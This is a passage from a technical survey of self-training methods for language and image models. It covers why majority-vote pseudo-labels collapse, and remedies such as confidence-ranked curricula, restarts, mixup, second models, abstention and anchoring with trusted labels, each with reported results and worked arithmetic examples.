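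They then trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. They chose one subset by how often the starting model was right, which requires the true answers, and another by how often its samples agreed, which does not. Training did not collapse on either subset in three passes, and the trained models did about as well as one trained on all of DAPO with true labels. Three passes over a third of the data take as many steps as one pass over all of it, so the comparison is fair in that respect. A 14-billion-parameter model also stayed stable on these subsets.

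The model's agreement with itself on the easy subset quickly reached about 90%, which left little for the reward to change. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why the model did not collapse, and say it still could with longer training. Leaving out the hard problems therefore only delayed collapse. The result gives no evidence that training on the easy third would have made the other two thirds safe to label.

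The easy subset was also smaller, so a random third of DAPO would have been a useful comparison. He et al. later found that small training sets resist collapse. Ding offers an explanation that covers both size and ease. Each problem has its own majority answer, but all the problems share parameters, and changes to some of these might push every answer the same way, for example toward a favorite number. With more problems, each one gets a smaller share of the training, so the model settles on each majority answer more slowly and a shared drift has more time to grow.

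For problems with two possible answers and three votes each, the average push toward the majority answer is

*F*(*p*) = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1),

where *p* is the probability of the answer the model favors. If the favored answers differ between problems but the starting confidence is the same, collapse sets in above roughly

*N_c* ≈ ln(1/*δ*) / (*λ*² · ln[*F*\*/*F*(*p*)])

problems. Here *δ* is the size of the initial chance imbalance, *λ* is the strength of the shared influence and *F*\* is the largest value *F* can take, about 0.096. Raising the starting confidence from 60% to 70% makes the critical number about five times as large. Above about 79%, a small shared drift dies out however many problems there are.

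Ding confirmed these predictions in simulations. In a small neural network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse and restoring it brought collapse back, although the network collapsed more often than the theory predicted. None of this involved a full language model, but it suggests why majority-vote rewards work badly on a pool of hard items, since the model starts out undecided on many of them.

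The damage can also be limited to some tasks. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that models whose majority-vote training had collapsed did much worse on four mathematics tests but about as well as before on coding and general knowledge tests. The coding and general knowledge tests do not depend on the boxed final answer that the training had corrupted.

### Easy-first training on logic puzzles

Testing whether easy-first ordering protects a model from its own wrong labels requires the same comparison with true labels. Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. For example, if Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", Ann must be a knave and Bob a knight. The puzzles get harder as the number of people grows.

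A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. A solution was labeled good if it got enough approvals, labeled bad if it got enough rejections, and discarded otherwise. The model was then trained with DPO on pairs of good and bad solutions.

The untrained model solved 31.0% of test puzzles with two to eight people. Training on its own verdicts for puzzles with two to five people in mixed order raised this to 41.1% at best. Training on puzzles with two or three people first, and then on those with four or five, raised it to 44.8%. When the model trained on the answer key instead of its verdicts, the same change of order raised accuracy from 48.8% to 53.3%. Easy-first ordering therefore helped at least as much when no labels were wrong, so the gain is not evidence that the ordering reduces confirmation bias.

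Even the gain from ordering is uncertain, because the easy-first model went through two rounds of labeling and training while the mixed model went through only one. Models trained only on the easy puzzles reached 43.3% after two rounds and 44.1% after three.

Other combinations in the same study are closer to starting from trusted easy examples. The ranges cover four settings for how many verdicts had to agree in the last round.

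| First round | Second round | All test puzzles | 6–8 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, own labels | None | 40.7% | 17.5% |
| Easy, own labels | Harder, own labels | 40.1–44.8% | 18.6–20.6% |
| Easy, true labels | None | 46.6% | 21.4% |
| Easy, true labels | Harder, own labels | 45.4–48.0% | 19.2–22.9% |
| Easy, true labels | Harder, true labels | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Easy, own labels | Harder, true labels | 53.3% | 29.8% |
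| Easy, own labels | Easy, true labels | 53.2% | 30.2% |

The fourth row matters most here. After training on true labels for the easy puzzles, the model trained on its own labels for harder ones, which on average gained nothing. True labels for the same harder puzzles added almost seven points. More surprisingly, the last row shows that true labels on easy puzzles alone did just as well when they came after a round of self-labeling. In these runs, a final round with true labels helped a lot, whether the puzzles were easy or harder, and helped far more than a final round with the model's own labels.

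The model's judgment of solutions explains part of this. Before training, it approved 26 of 50 correct solutions and 21 of 50 wrong ones, barely better than guessing. After one round, it approved 31 of the correct solutions and 9 of the wrong ones. Self-labeling also made the model more reliable without widening the range of puzzles it could solve, as the sharpening account predicts. Three rounds on easy puzzles raised its accuracy on a single attempt by 13 points, but the share of puzzles it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%.

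A larger Gemma model, with 12 billion parameters, did much better. With written feedback that let it revise its solutions, it reached 52.8%, compared with 53.6% with true labels. But Qi and colleagues trained it only on puzzles with two or three people, so it is unclear how well it would have labeled harder ones. A 1-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing.

### Relabeling through the prompt

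In bootstrapped few-shot prompting, the model's earlier predictions serve as the examples for the next pass. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues used this technique to find out which parts of internal coherence maximization make it effective. To test whether internal coherence maximization succeeds by labeling easy items first, they kept only the 64 most confident "true" and 64 most confident "false" predictions out of 512 as examples for the next pass.

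After one pass, selecting predictions by confidence helped on questions about misconceptions but made little difference on school mathematics or on choosing the better of two replies. After several passes, it was not much better than selecting at random. On the last two tasks, the most confident quarter of the first predictions was only slightly more accurate than the average, so sorting by confidence could not help much.

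Prompts with randomly labeled examples closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones, presumably because the examples showed the model what the task was. Ordinary bootstrapping with an added check for contradictions closed 83% to 100% of the gap. Self-labeling can therefore look very good on these small datasets even when the labels contribute only part of the improvement.

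The results were different when Shrivastava and colleagues fine-tuned on more data. Their procedure labels 512 examples, trains on them, and uses the updated model to label the next 512. With true labels, increasing the training set from about 2,000 examples to about 30,000 raised accuracy by roughly 10 points. The self-labeling methods either gained less, in most cases nothing, or collapsed within one or two passes to about 50–55% accuracy, which is close to guessing on a true-or-false task. Labeling all the examples once and keeping those labels prevented the collapse, but the bootstrapped methods still did not improve with the larger dataset.

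They also reran internal coherence maximization with the original code and settings. On pairs of replies, label accuracy rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46% before the algorithm had labeled all 256 examples. On blog posts, it reached about 65% and then fell to 60%. Other researchers told them of similar problems. This algorithm never changes the model's weights, so the labels in the prompt were enough to cause the drop in accuracy.

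The high score that *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reported on misconceptions also deserves less weight, because the contradiction rule for that dataset came from the true labels. If four answers name four different cities and all are wrong, the rule forces them to share one label, so a model that recognizes one obvious mistake gets the other three right without having to judge them.

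### What the stable runs had in common

EasyRL and the majority-vote runs that collapsed on DAPO started from the same model. EasyRL trained on about 19,000 problems over three rounds, counting the seeds each round, and its score was still rising at the end. The majority-vote runs began to fail after 6,400 to 9,600 problems, so the amount of training cannot be the whole explanation for the collapse.

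How often the labels change looks more important. EasyRL made new labels three times, while majority-vote training made them at every step. In the fine-tuning experiment, the model made new labels after every 512 examples, which meant nearly 60 rounds of relabeling per pass through 30,000 examples and about four per pass through 2,000. Fixed labels prevented collapse in that experiment. They also prevented it for Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on one majority vote from the starting model and got results comparable to those from fresh votes. The logic-puzzle runs, which never collapsed, had at most three or four rounds.

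This seems to conflict with Wilson and colleagues' finding that fresh votes give a more useful update than frozen ones, but both can be true because that finding covers the first steps of training and the collapses came later. EasyRL also differed in using a lower learning rate, filtering the pseudo-labels, and including true answers in every round. Nobody has yet removed the seeds from its later rounds while changing nothing else, so how much they helped is unknown.

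Stability did not guarantee progress on the hard items, as the logic puzzles show. He et al. argue that self-generated rewards work when a model's confidence matches its correctness. This match is most likely on the easy problems, which already have trusted labels.

Every hard item in these experiments had a definite answer, which the researchers hid from the model and later used for scoring. They also used such answers to choose settings. Yu and colleagues chose 0.3 after comparing five values on the same tests they report, and the smaller model's averages ranged from 37.6% to 40.3%. The 44.8% on the logic puzzles came from the best of four settings. The worst gave 40.1%, slightly below what the model scored before it labeled any of the harder puzzles. A developer without the answers would have had to choose a setting without knowing how well each one scored.

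## Remedies that need no further labels

A developer who cannot get more trusted labels can still change how the model makes, selects and uses its own labels. How much this helps depends mainly on the kind of error. *Random* errors vary between attempts or training runs, such as when a model gets a different step wrong each time. *Systematic* errors recur because they share a cause, such as the left-to-right rule in the invented arithmetic pool. Each of the six remedies below can reduce random errors, but none reliably catches a confident systematic error, because none adds trusted information about which answers are correct.

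### Starting with the most confident labels

Many self-training methods accept only pseudo-labels above a fixed confidence cutoff, such as 90%. *Curriculum Labeling* (Cascante-Bonilla, Tan and colleagues, 2020) replaces the cutoff with a schedule based on confidence rank.

1. Train a network on the labeled images.
2. Label every unlabeled image and rank the labels by confidence.
3. Train a new network on the labeled images and the most confident 20% of the pseudo-labels.
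4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the top 40%, 60% and 80%, and finally with all the pseudo-labels.

Each round relabels and ranks the whole pool, so a wrong label from an early round can change or drop out of the training set. The table shows test error on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, when 4,000 images are labeled. The numbers in brackets show how many pseudo-labels are in use.

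| Round | Cutoff of 90% | Cutoff of 99.95% | Rank schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled images only | 18.3% | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| 1 | 15.3% (35,000) | 17.2% (13,000) | 15.4% (8,000) |
| 2 | 14.5% (41,000) | 15.2% (14,000) | 11.6% (16,000) |
| 3 | 13.9% (43,000) | 14.6% (14,000) | 10.8% (24,000) |
| 4 | 14.0% (44,000) | 14.8% (17,000) | 9.5% (32,000) |
| 5 | 12.9% (44,000) | 15.3% (15,000) | 8.9% (41,000) |

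By the last round, the schedule was using nearly as many pseudo-labels as the 90% cutoff, but its error was four percentage points lower. The order of adding labels therefore seems to matter more than excluding doubtful ones. Smaller steps made little difference. In a stronger setup, adding 5% at a time took 16 rounds and ended at 5.3% error, while five rounds of 20% ended at 5.4%.

The method assumes that more confident labels are more often correct. Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues give a theoretical argument for favoring them, but its loss compares the network's predictions on unlabeled images with its own earlier predictions. The argument therefore shows that confident labels are easy to fit, not that they are correct. In their experiments, the labeled images were also no easier than the rest.

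Language-model versions usually measure confidence by agreement between answers, as EasyRL does when it accepts two matching ones. *Learning What to Practice* (2026) presents DiagEvo, which trains on majority votes for questions generated during training. DiagEvo filters these questions by difficulty and by the ratio of votes between the two most common answers, which removes questions whose top answer won narrowly. The same paper describes EMPO, which also sets a lower limit on disagreement, so it skips questions whose answers nearly all have the same meaning.

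A confidence threshold can fail even on ordinary tasks. In *Efficient Learning for Product Attributes with Compact Multimodal Models* (2025), a small model that reads images and text answered each question seven times and trained on the consensus answer when confidence exceeded 50%. Repeating this lowered its accuracy. The paper suggests that the seven attempts were too similar, so their agreement increasingly reflected the model's biases.

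Ranking by confidence works against random error. As with the tiers of difficulty, though, it lets the most confident systematic errors in first.

### Restarting from the original weights

A wrong pseudo-label can persist in the training set and in the model's weights. Relabeling the pool can correct it in the training set. To remove its effect on the weights as well, Cascante-Bonilla and colleagues started each round with a newly initialized network instead of continuing to train the old one.

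On CIFAR-10, the network that kept its weights was slightly ahead after two rounds, with 8.0% error against 8.6% for the restarted network. The restarted network took the lead in the third round, and after five rounds it had 5.4% error against 6.4%. One would expect this pattern if inherited weights save some learning at first but carry a growing number of old mistakes.

Restarting an image network from random weights erases everything it learned about wolves and huskies. Returning a language model to its pretrained weights, as *Getting the Parameters Right* does, removes what self-training added but restores everything from pretraining, including any misconceptions. The new model also trains on pseudo-labels from the previous one, so the old mistakes can return through the training set.

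*Co-rewarding* includes a related test with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. A slowly updated copy of the model supplied the pseudo-labels, and their accuracy rose steadily during training. When the copy was frozen at its starting weights, their accuracy stayed around 25%, because a copy that cannot pick up new errors also cannot improve. With restarting, the labels can still improve because the newest model makes them for the next round.

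Restarts counter random errors that build up during training, but not errors that the seeds or pretraining would produce again. They therefore help on hard items only if the original model, trained afresh, would tend toward the right answer.

### Soft labels and mixup

When the network mistook a wolf for a husky, it trained on the *hard* pseudo-label "husky", which raised its confidence. A *soft* pseudo-label keeps the full prediction of 60% husky and 40% wolf. Because this label equals the prediction, the gradient on the "husky" score is zero, so training on it neither makes the network more confident nor corrects the mistake.

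Arazo and colleagues used soft labels and updated them after each pass through the data. Because a network learns little from labels that stay vague, they also penalized it for spreading probability over several classes, which brings back some of the pressure toward confidence. A further penalty discouraged the network from agreeing with its own labels simply by putting every image in the same class. For this penalty, they assumed that the classes were equally common, but a developer rarely knows what share of a pool of hard proofs is valid.

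Their main remedy was *mixup*, an existing technique that trains the network on blends of two examples, *p* and *q*:

*x* = *δx_p* + (1 − *δ*)*x_q*

*y* = *δy_p* + (1 − *δ*)*y_q*

Here *x* is the input, *y* is the label and *δ* is a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose the wolf picture is wrongly labeled "husky" and the other picture is a correctly labeled cat. With *δ* = 0.7, each pixel of the mixed picture is 70% wolf picture and 30% cat picture, and the label is 70% husky and 30% cat. The network seldom sees the unmixed wolf picture labeled 100% husky, so it has less chance to memorize that wrong label.

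Arazo and colleagues illustrate the effect with the "two moons" pattern, 1,000 points in two interlocking crescents, with four labeled points in each. Without mixup, the network's boundary was a straight line that cut through both crescents. With mixup, the boundary was smoother and followed their shape better.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, mixup reduced the error from 11.4% to 7.2%. With 500 labels, mixup reduced the error from 52.4% to 32.1%, and getting it much lower also required a minimum share of trusted labels in every batch. Arazo and colleagues also measured confirmation bias directly, by tracking how certain the network was on images it got wrong, and found that mixup reduced this certainty.

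Mixup blends two inputs and gives the result a blend of their labels. This is reasonable for photographs but makes little sense for proofs, because half of a valid proof joined to half of an invalid one is not 50% valid. Soft labels transfer more easily. RESTRAIN, a 2025 method for language models, uses softly weighted pseudo-labels instead of one winning answer, and penalizes low-confidence responses. *What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists a score of 16.7% on a 30-problem competition for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with RESTRAIN, compared with 10.0% for ordinary majority-vote training.

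Softening slows the growth of the model's confidence in all labels, including those with random or systematic errors. Correct labels on nearby examples may then outweigh the random errors, but systematic errors remain because they have no correct labels nearby to counteract them.

### Asking a second model

Two models that make different mistakes can correct each other. Yao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *CLS* (short for cross labeling supervision), trained two image networks with the same design but different random starting weights. Each network learned from its own labels and from the other's most confident ones. The weight of a label was

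*w* = 1 − *H* / log *C*,

where *H* is the entropy of the prediction and *C* is the number of classes. The weight is 1 for complete certainty and 0 for an even spread. The networks exchanged only labels with a weight above 0.85, partly to keep them from becoming copies of each other.

With 40 labeled images from CIFAR-10, the full method reached 91.8% accuracy. With only one network, it reached 90.2%, so the second network added about 1.6 points. On a harder set with 100 classes and 400 labels, the second network added 2.5 points. As training went on, the two networks gave the same label more and more often, even though their weights remained quite different.

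*Debiased Self-Training for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) uses separate parts of one network to produce pseudo-labels and to learn from them. The network turns an image into a list of features, and two small final layers, called *heads*, turn the features into labels. One head trains only on trusted labels and produces the pseudo-labels. The other trains on those pseudo-labels and is discarded after training. A wrong pseudo-label can still affect the shared features, but it never directly trains the head that produced it.

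The separation addresses what Chen, Jiang and colleagues call *training bias*, the errors that self-training adds. They found that an earlier method, FixMatch, raised accuracy on some image classes from 60% to 80% but lowered it on others from 15% to zero. *Data bias* is the errors that exist before self-training because the labeled examples are few or unrepresentative. To reduce it, they train a "worst-case" head to be correct on every labeled image while disagreeing as much as possible with the current pseudo-labels. They then adjust the features so that even this head has to agree with the pseudo-labels. On standard benchmarks, the full method improved on the best earlier ones by an average of 6.3%.

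The worst-case head closely resembles the rival rules discussed earlier, which fit all the seeds and differ on hard items. Making the rival impossible to learn helps if the current pseudo-labels are right. But if the pseudo-labels follow the wrong rule, the head that disagrees with them may be the correct one, and the same adjustment could suppress it.

*Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) trains separate language models that share no weights. Each model earns a reward when its answer matches the other's majority vote. Across seven tests, this improved the starting models by 3.0 to 7.9 percentage points on average. It also remained stable in a comparison where a model rewarded by its own votes collapsed. Pairs from the same model family soon agreed on most problems. Pairs from different families shared fewer errors at the start, disagreed for longer and were more accurate for most of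 training.

The pairing matters because, in their simplified theory for two possible answers, a model moves toward the correct answer on average if the other model's vote is right more than half the time, and away from it otherwise. When both votes are usually wrong, each model makes the other worse. When only one is usually right, that model can correct its partner, but the partner also pulls it toward the mistake.

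*CoVerRL* (2026) uses the same model for the second opinion: the model solves a problem, then acts as a verifier that tries to filter out consistent errors. This could work where checking an answer is easier than finding one. But the verifier learns from pseudo-labels that begin as majority votes, and it shares its weights with the solver, so a misconception can easily affect both.

Adding a second model to check the labels helps reduce random errors and systematic errors that only one of the models makes. This approach assumes that the models fail on different hard examples, which is least likely when they learned from the same seed examples or similar text.

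### Withholding a label and ruling answers out

Another option is to leave a question unlabeled when the vote is weak. This matters in group-relative training because answers that match the pseudo-label get a larger advantage when there are fewer of them. If a share *f* of the answers match, each has an advantage of √((1 − *f*)/*f*), which is 2 when *f* is 20% and 0.23 when *f* is 95%.

SCRL, the method in *What If Consensus Lies?*, treats the most common answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. Separately, it gives a *negative label* to any answer with less than 12.5% of the votes if the model was at least as uncertain as usual while writing it. Training then makes that answer less likely, which the developer can do without knowing the right one.

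CLS had used a simpler negative label in 2022, ruling out the class to which a network assigned the lowest probability. Such labels are nearly always correct but carry little information, since ruling out one of 100 classes leaves 99.

On AIME25, the 30-problem competition set, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 1.9% to 8.4% with SCRL and to 2.6% with ordinary majority voting. Without negative labels, SCRL reached only 1.2%. On an easier competition set, SCRL scored 41.5%, and removing the strict voting rule made almost no difference. Yan and colleagues found that the negative labels on the easier set were almost all correct throughout training.

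That accuracy is less impressive than it sounds because a question has many possible wrong answers, so most rare answers are wrong. A hard item is at risk when its correct answer is also rare. The uncertainty test is meant to protect such items, and correct solutions did have lower average entropy than incorrect ones (0.208 against 0.288 on one set and 0.245 against 0.272 on another). But the gap is small, so the test will probably misclassify some correct solutions.

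Withholding labels when votes are split can also lower accuracy. On a set of physics problems, the small Qwen model scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with plain voting. Different rounding and equivalent formulas had split the votes for correct answers, so SCRL often withheld the positive label. Abstention mainly protects against random error. It also avoids training on a systematic error if that error produces only a weak majority, but it relies on wrong answers to hard items being scattered or hesitant.

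### Moving the vote to easier problems

A model that gives conflicting answers to a hard problem may answer simpler, related ones consistently. *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses this in a method called STONE.

1. The model tries each problem eight times. The method selects problems on which at most six attempts agree.
2. For each selected problem, the model writes three easier related problems, called *stepping stones*, and tries each one eight times. The method keeps up to two of them if at least six attempts agree, the agreement is higher than on the original problem, and the answer is different.
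3. A frozen copy of the starting model, the teacher, sees the hard problem and worked solutions to the stones, with their final answers removed. The student sees only the hard problem and attempts it. The teacher assigns probabilities to each next piece of text in that attempt, and the student learns to match them.

A stone must have a different answer from the original problem. This excludes stones that just restate the problem, which would pass its unreliable vote to the teacher. The hard problem never receives a pseudo-label.

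A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was unsure about 9,218 of its 29,434 training problems. On 28% of these, no answer received half the votes. On the rest, the most common answer was wrong 31% of the time. Average agreement was 77% on the stones and 54% on the hard problems, but the method had selected the hard problems because their agreement was low.

Chen, Xiao and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 to audit the stones. It judged 78% of the stones in use to be well posed and correctly answered, compared with 27% of the rejected ones. Where the vote on the original problem was wrong, the share for stones in use was still 81%. But the labeling model had agreed on a wrong answer for about one in ten of the well-posed stones.

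Without long private reasoning, STONE raised the model's average score on five mathematics tests from 41.0% to 54.2%. A similar method that showed the teacher true solutions to the hard problems reached 46.3%. With long reasoning, STONE's gain was only 2.7 points. These scores use the best saved version of the model for each test, and choosing that version requires the test answers. The stones barely increased the share of hard problems that the teacher could solve, so the student seems to learn better ways of reasoning rather than the answers to those problems.

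A simplified proof shows why easier problems can give a better signal. Suppose a problem has *k* independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability at most *p̄*. If two attempts must agree on every step to reach the same answer, the probability that they do is at most *p̄*^*k*. For 20 steps at 90% each, this bound is 12%. If the model gets a single step right at least 70% of the time, the probability that six or more of eight attempts give the same wrong answer is at most 4%.

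Chen, Xiao and colleagues point out that this proof assumes there are no systematic or correlated errors. STONE addresses random errors that accumulate over a long solution. It assumes that the model is reliable on easier items related to the hard one, but a wrong rule can give equally consistent answers on those items.

### One confident mistake and six remedies

Item E in the invented arithmetic pool, 20 − 2 × (7 − 3), shows how the remedies handle a shared systematic error. The correct answer is 12. Suppose a model has learned from the seeds to solve any brackets first and then work from left to right. It answers 72 in 95% of its samples and 12 in the rest. A second model trained on similar data does the same.

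| Remedy | Effect on item E | Catches the error? |
|---|---|---|
| Confident labels first | 72 ranks high and enters early | No |
| Restarting | The new model learns the same rule from the same seeds | No |
| Soft labels and mixup | Confidence in 72 grows more slowly, if at all | No |
| Second model | The other model also votes for 72 | No |
| Abstention and negative labels | 72 passes easily, and 12 may receive a negative label | No |
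| Easier related problems | The method usually skips the item | No, but it avoids training on 72 |

Restarting would help if the model had favored 72 only slightly at first and self-training had raised its confidence to 95%. Here the confidence comes from the seeds, so it returns after every restart.

The second model would help if it were trained on different data and used the usual order of operations. Otherwise, cross labeling would pass the mistake on. With ten possible answers, a prediction that gives 95% to one answer and 5% to another has a weight of 0.91, above the 0.85 needed for an exchange. A labeling head trained only on trusted labels would not prevent the mistake either, because those labels are consistent with the wrong rule.

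The answer 72 has far more votes than SCRL requires. The correct answer, 12, has only 5%, so SCRL gives it a negative label if the model was hesitant when writing it. Even without that label, group-relative training gives each 12 an advantage of −4.36 and each 72 an advantage of +0.23 when a group contains only these two answers. These values are the same whatever the exact rewards, as long as 72 earns more.

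STONE selects a problem only if at most six of eight attempts agree. At 95% agreement, this happens about 6% of the time. If STONE selected item E, the model might write 10 − 2 × 3 as the stone and answer 24 instead of 4 in every attempt. That stone would meet the conditions for use, and its worked solution would show the teacher the wrong rule. For this item, the best any of the six remedies does is leave the error unchanged.

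### When relabeling cannot remove the bias

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) prove in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* that, in one setting, having a capable model relabel the items after seeing examples still leaves an error that does not disappear with more data.

The setting has a strong pretrained model and a weaker model that has learned the desired task imperfectly. The strong model is assumed to contain several hidden *concepts*, or ways of answering, including the right one. Its only fault is that it uses them in the wrong proportions. In *label refinement*, a developer shows the strong model examples labeled by the weak one and asks it to label new items. The refined labels then follow

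*q*_refined(*y* | *x*) = Σ_*k* *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*) · *q̂*(*k* | *x*),

with

*q̂*(*k* | *x*) = Σ_*k′* *q*(*k′* | *x*) · *P*(*k* | *x*, *k′*).

Here *x* is an item, *y* is its label and *q*(*k′* | *x*) is the correct share of concept *k′*. The term *P*(*k* | *x*, *k′*) is the probability that the strong model infers concept *k* from the examples when the intended concept is *k′*. Some refined labels will generally be wrong unless the inferred shares *q̂* equal the correct ones.

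Suppose the developer wants labels for validity, but the model has an 80% chance of inferring that the label means "valid" and a 20% chance of inferring that it means "persuasive to experts". On a proof where the two concepts disagree, 20% of its labels will be wrong. Labeling a million more proofs the same way leaves that error rate at 20%. A majority vote among repeated labels for the same proof would correct these errors, but if the probabilities were reversed, the vote would almost always choose the wrong label.

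More examples in the prompt can help if they distinguish the candidate concepts, such as "valid" and "persuasive". The model gives each concept a weight that is roughly its starting weight multiplied by how well it predicts the examples. If the examples are all easy, both concepts may predict every label equally well. A model that starts at 30% "valid" and 70% "persuasive" then stays there, however many easy examples are added.

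Somerstep and colleagues prove a similar result for *weak training*, in which the strong model trains directly on the weak labels. Both results concern a separate weak teacher and a single round of relabeling, so they do not describe how errors develop in a self-training loop. They also do not rule out improvement, since refined labels can be much better than the weak ones and still be biased.

The proof includes an idealized alternative that does converge to the right answers. It separates the strong model's concepts and then uses the weak labels to estimate how often each should appear. Somerstep and colleagues tested a simple version on a task where GPT-4o-mini had to adopt a persona. They clustered its responses, picked the cluster closest to the weak models' responses and fine-tuned on it. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. Refinement also preserved accuracy but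 transferred the persona only partly, and training on the weak models' responses reduced accuracy.

A persona is visible in almost every response, so the weak labels could identify the right cluster. The theory requires this kind of match, with each concept in the weak labels closer to its own counterpart in the strong model than to any other. Easy seeds that fit both "valid" and "persuasive" do not meet that condition. Clustering might still separate the two sets of answers to the hard proofs, but the developer would not know which set to keep.

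## Remedies that keep trusted labels in the training

Remedies that need no further labels don't correct the left-to-right rule, which gives 72 for 20 − 2 × (7 − 3), because nothing in them contradicts it. A trusted label can contradict the rule, but only on an item where the rule gives the wrong answer. The value of *anchoring*, which means keeping trusted labels in the training or in the selection of pseudo-labels, therefore depends on where those labels come from. In the most successful experiments, they came from the same range of difficulty as the unlabeled items, but a developer who starts from easy seeds doesn't have such labels.

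### Four ways to anchor

A developer can reserve part of every training batch for trusted labels, as Arazo and colleagues did with images. Suppose the training set holds 100 trusted labels and 9,900 pseudo-labels. A random batch of 100 items contains one trusted label on average, and more than a third of batches contain none. Reserving 25 places in each batch for trusted labels makes each one appear 25 times as often.

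How strongly a seed affects the model depends on whether the model still gets it wrong. In group-relative training, a seed that the model always answers correctly has no effect, but if one of eight sampled answers is wrong, that answer has an advantage of −2.65. Including easy seeds in every batch should therefore protect well against empty agreement, because a model that starts answering 1 to every problem will immediately get the seeds wrong. Easy seeds don't help if the model has learned a wrong rule but can still answer them correctly with it.

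Another option is to put the trusted labels into the loss function. Training then minimizes

(coherence loss on the unlabeled items) + *λ* · (error on the trusted items),

where *λ* sets how much the trusted items count. Alternatively, a developer can make many candidate predictors without labels and use the trusted labels to choose among them. Several recent methods for language models instead use trusted labels to judge which pseudo-labels to believe.

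### Trusted labels from the same range

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (*TRAPO*, 2025) present TraPO, a method for judging a pseudo-label by how the model's agreement on it changes during training.

1. Train on the labeled questions alone for a warm-up period, but sample answers to the unlabeled questions too.
2. After each pass, record the share of samples that match the true answer (for a labeled question) or the majority answer (for an unlabeled one).
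3. Compare the record of each unlabeled question with the average record of the labeled ones.
4. Train on the labeled questions and on the unlabeled ones with the most similar records. Add those records to the average.

The comparison uses cosine similarity. If *u_j* is the share for an unlabeled question after pass *j* and *r_j* is the average for the labeled ones, the similarity is

Σ *u_j r_j* / (√Σ *u_j*² · √Σ *r_j*²).

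The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Training questions | Average score |
|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabeled, best of four methods | 38.3% |
| 1,000 labeled | 39.4% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, simply mixed | 39.2–40.0% |
| 1,000 labeled and 3,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 42.6% |
| 4,000 labeled | 43.1% |
| 4,000 labeled and 12,000 unlabeled, TraPO | 45.6% |
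| 45,000 labeled | 45.5% |

Without the filter, mixing trusted labels with self-generated rewards added at most 0.6 points over the trusted labels alone. Nearly all the benefit came from the filter. With it, 3,000 unlabeled questions helped almost as much as 3,000 labeled ones.

The labeled and unlabeled questions came from the same mathematics dataset, so the labeled ones were presumably no easier than the unlabeled ones. In a second experiment, which tested a change of subject but not a move from easy to hard questions, Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labeled mathematics questions with 1,000 unlabeled questions on other subjects. TraPO reached 41.0% on the mathematics tests, compared with 41.9% when all 2,000 questions had true labels.

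With easy seeds, the filter could favor the wrong items, because it measures whether agreement grows as it does on the seeds, and agreement on a wrong answer can grow in the same way. Suppose the average share of correct answers on the seeds rises from 30% to 50%, 70% and 80% over four passes. Practice also strengthens the model's left-to-right rule, and the share of samples giving the wrong answer, 72, to the hard item rises from 60% to 69%, 77% and 84%. The similarity between the two records is 0.98. A question that the model answers correctly every time has a similarity of only 0.95, because its record is flat.

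Accepted records also join the average, so an early mistake slightly changes the standard for later items. In their work on DE-Venus, Yang and colleagues describe a newer version of TraPO that goes further and promotes unlabeled questions into the trusted set. To be promoted, a question must have high, rising and historically stable agreement, but a confident systematic error can meet all three conditions.

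*GeoMin* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that 81.8% of the pseudo-labels TraPO's filter accepted were correct, but that it accepted only 12.3% of all the correct ones. The filter rejects questions that depart from the average, but results on individual questions often fluctuate during training even when the model is learning them well.

Their own method, GeoMin, looks at the model's activations instead. For each sampled answer, it takes the activations at the last token and keeps only their direction, written as a vector *z* of length 1. It then describes the directions of correct and incorrect answers to labeled questions with one distribution each,

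*f*(*z*) = *C*(*κ*) · exp(*κ* *μ* · *z*),

where *μ* is the average direction, *κ* measures how tightly the directions cluster around it, and *C*(*κ*) makes the probabilities add up to one. A voted label gets a high score if the answers that agree with it lie close to the "correct" distribution and the remaining answers lie close to the "incorrect" one. GeoMin divides the scores into a high and a low group and trains on the high one.

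The two distributions barely differ before training, so GeoMin first trains for 100 steps on labeled questions alone. For the next 300 steps, it uses batches that mix labeled and unlabeled questions and keeps updating the distributions from the labeled answers. Its filter was 89.5% accurate and accepted 88.5% of the correct pseudo-labels.

With true labels for 10% of the questions, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with GeoMin averaged 47.9% on the mathematics tests, compared with 43.8% with TraPO and 46.7% with ordinary training on all the labels. With 1% of the labels, GeoMin reached 44.2%. Removing its second stage, the only one that uses unlabeled questions, lowered the 47.9% average to 46.2%. Training on the labeled tenth alone, with extra weight on confusing questions, therefore almost matched ordinary training on every label. The pseudo-labels helped, but much of the result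 seems to come from how well the model learned from a few true labels.

All the questions, labeled and unlabeled, were rated 6 or higher for difficulty, so GeoMin's "correct" direction came from correct answers to hard questions. Zhu and colleagues did not test whether a direction learned on easy questions would still separate correct answers from incorrect ones on hard questions.

### Paying for labels on the hard items

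In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the damage in self-training comes from wrong labels. They trained three Qwen models on voted labels for a large set of competition problems. Accuracy rose at first and then fell quickly. When they used the true answers to mask the wrong pseudo-labels, training stayed stable. This is strong evidence that the wrong labels caused the collapse. However, masking also reduces the amount of training data, and He and colleagues had found that using less data protects against collapse, so the reduction may explain part of the difference.

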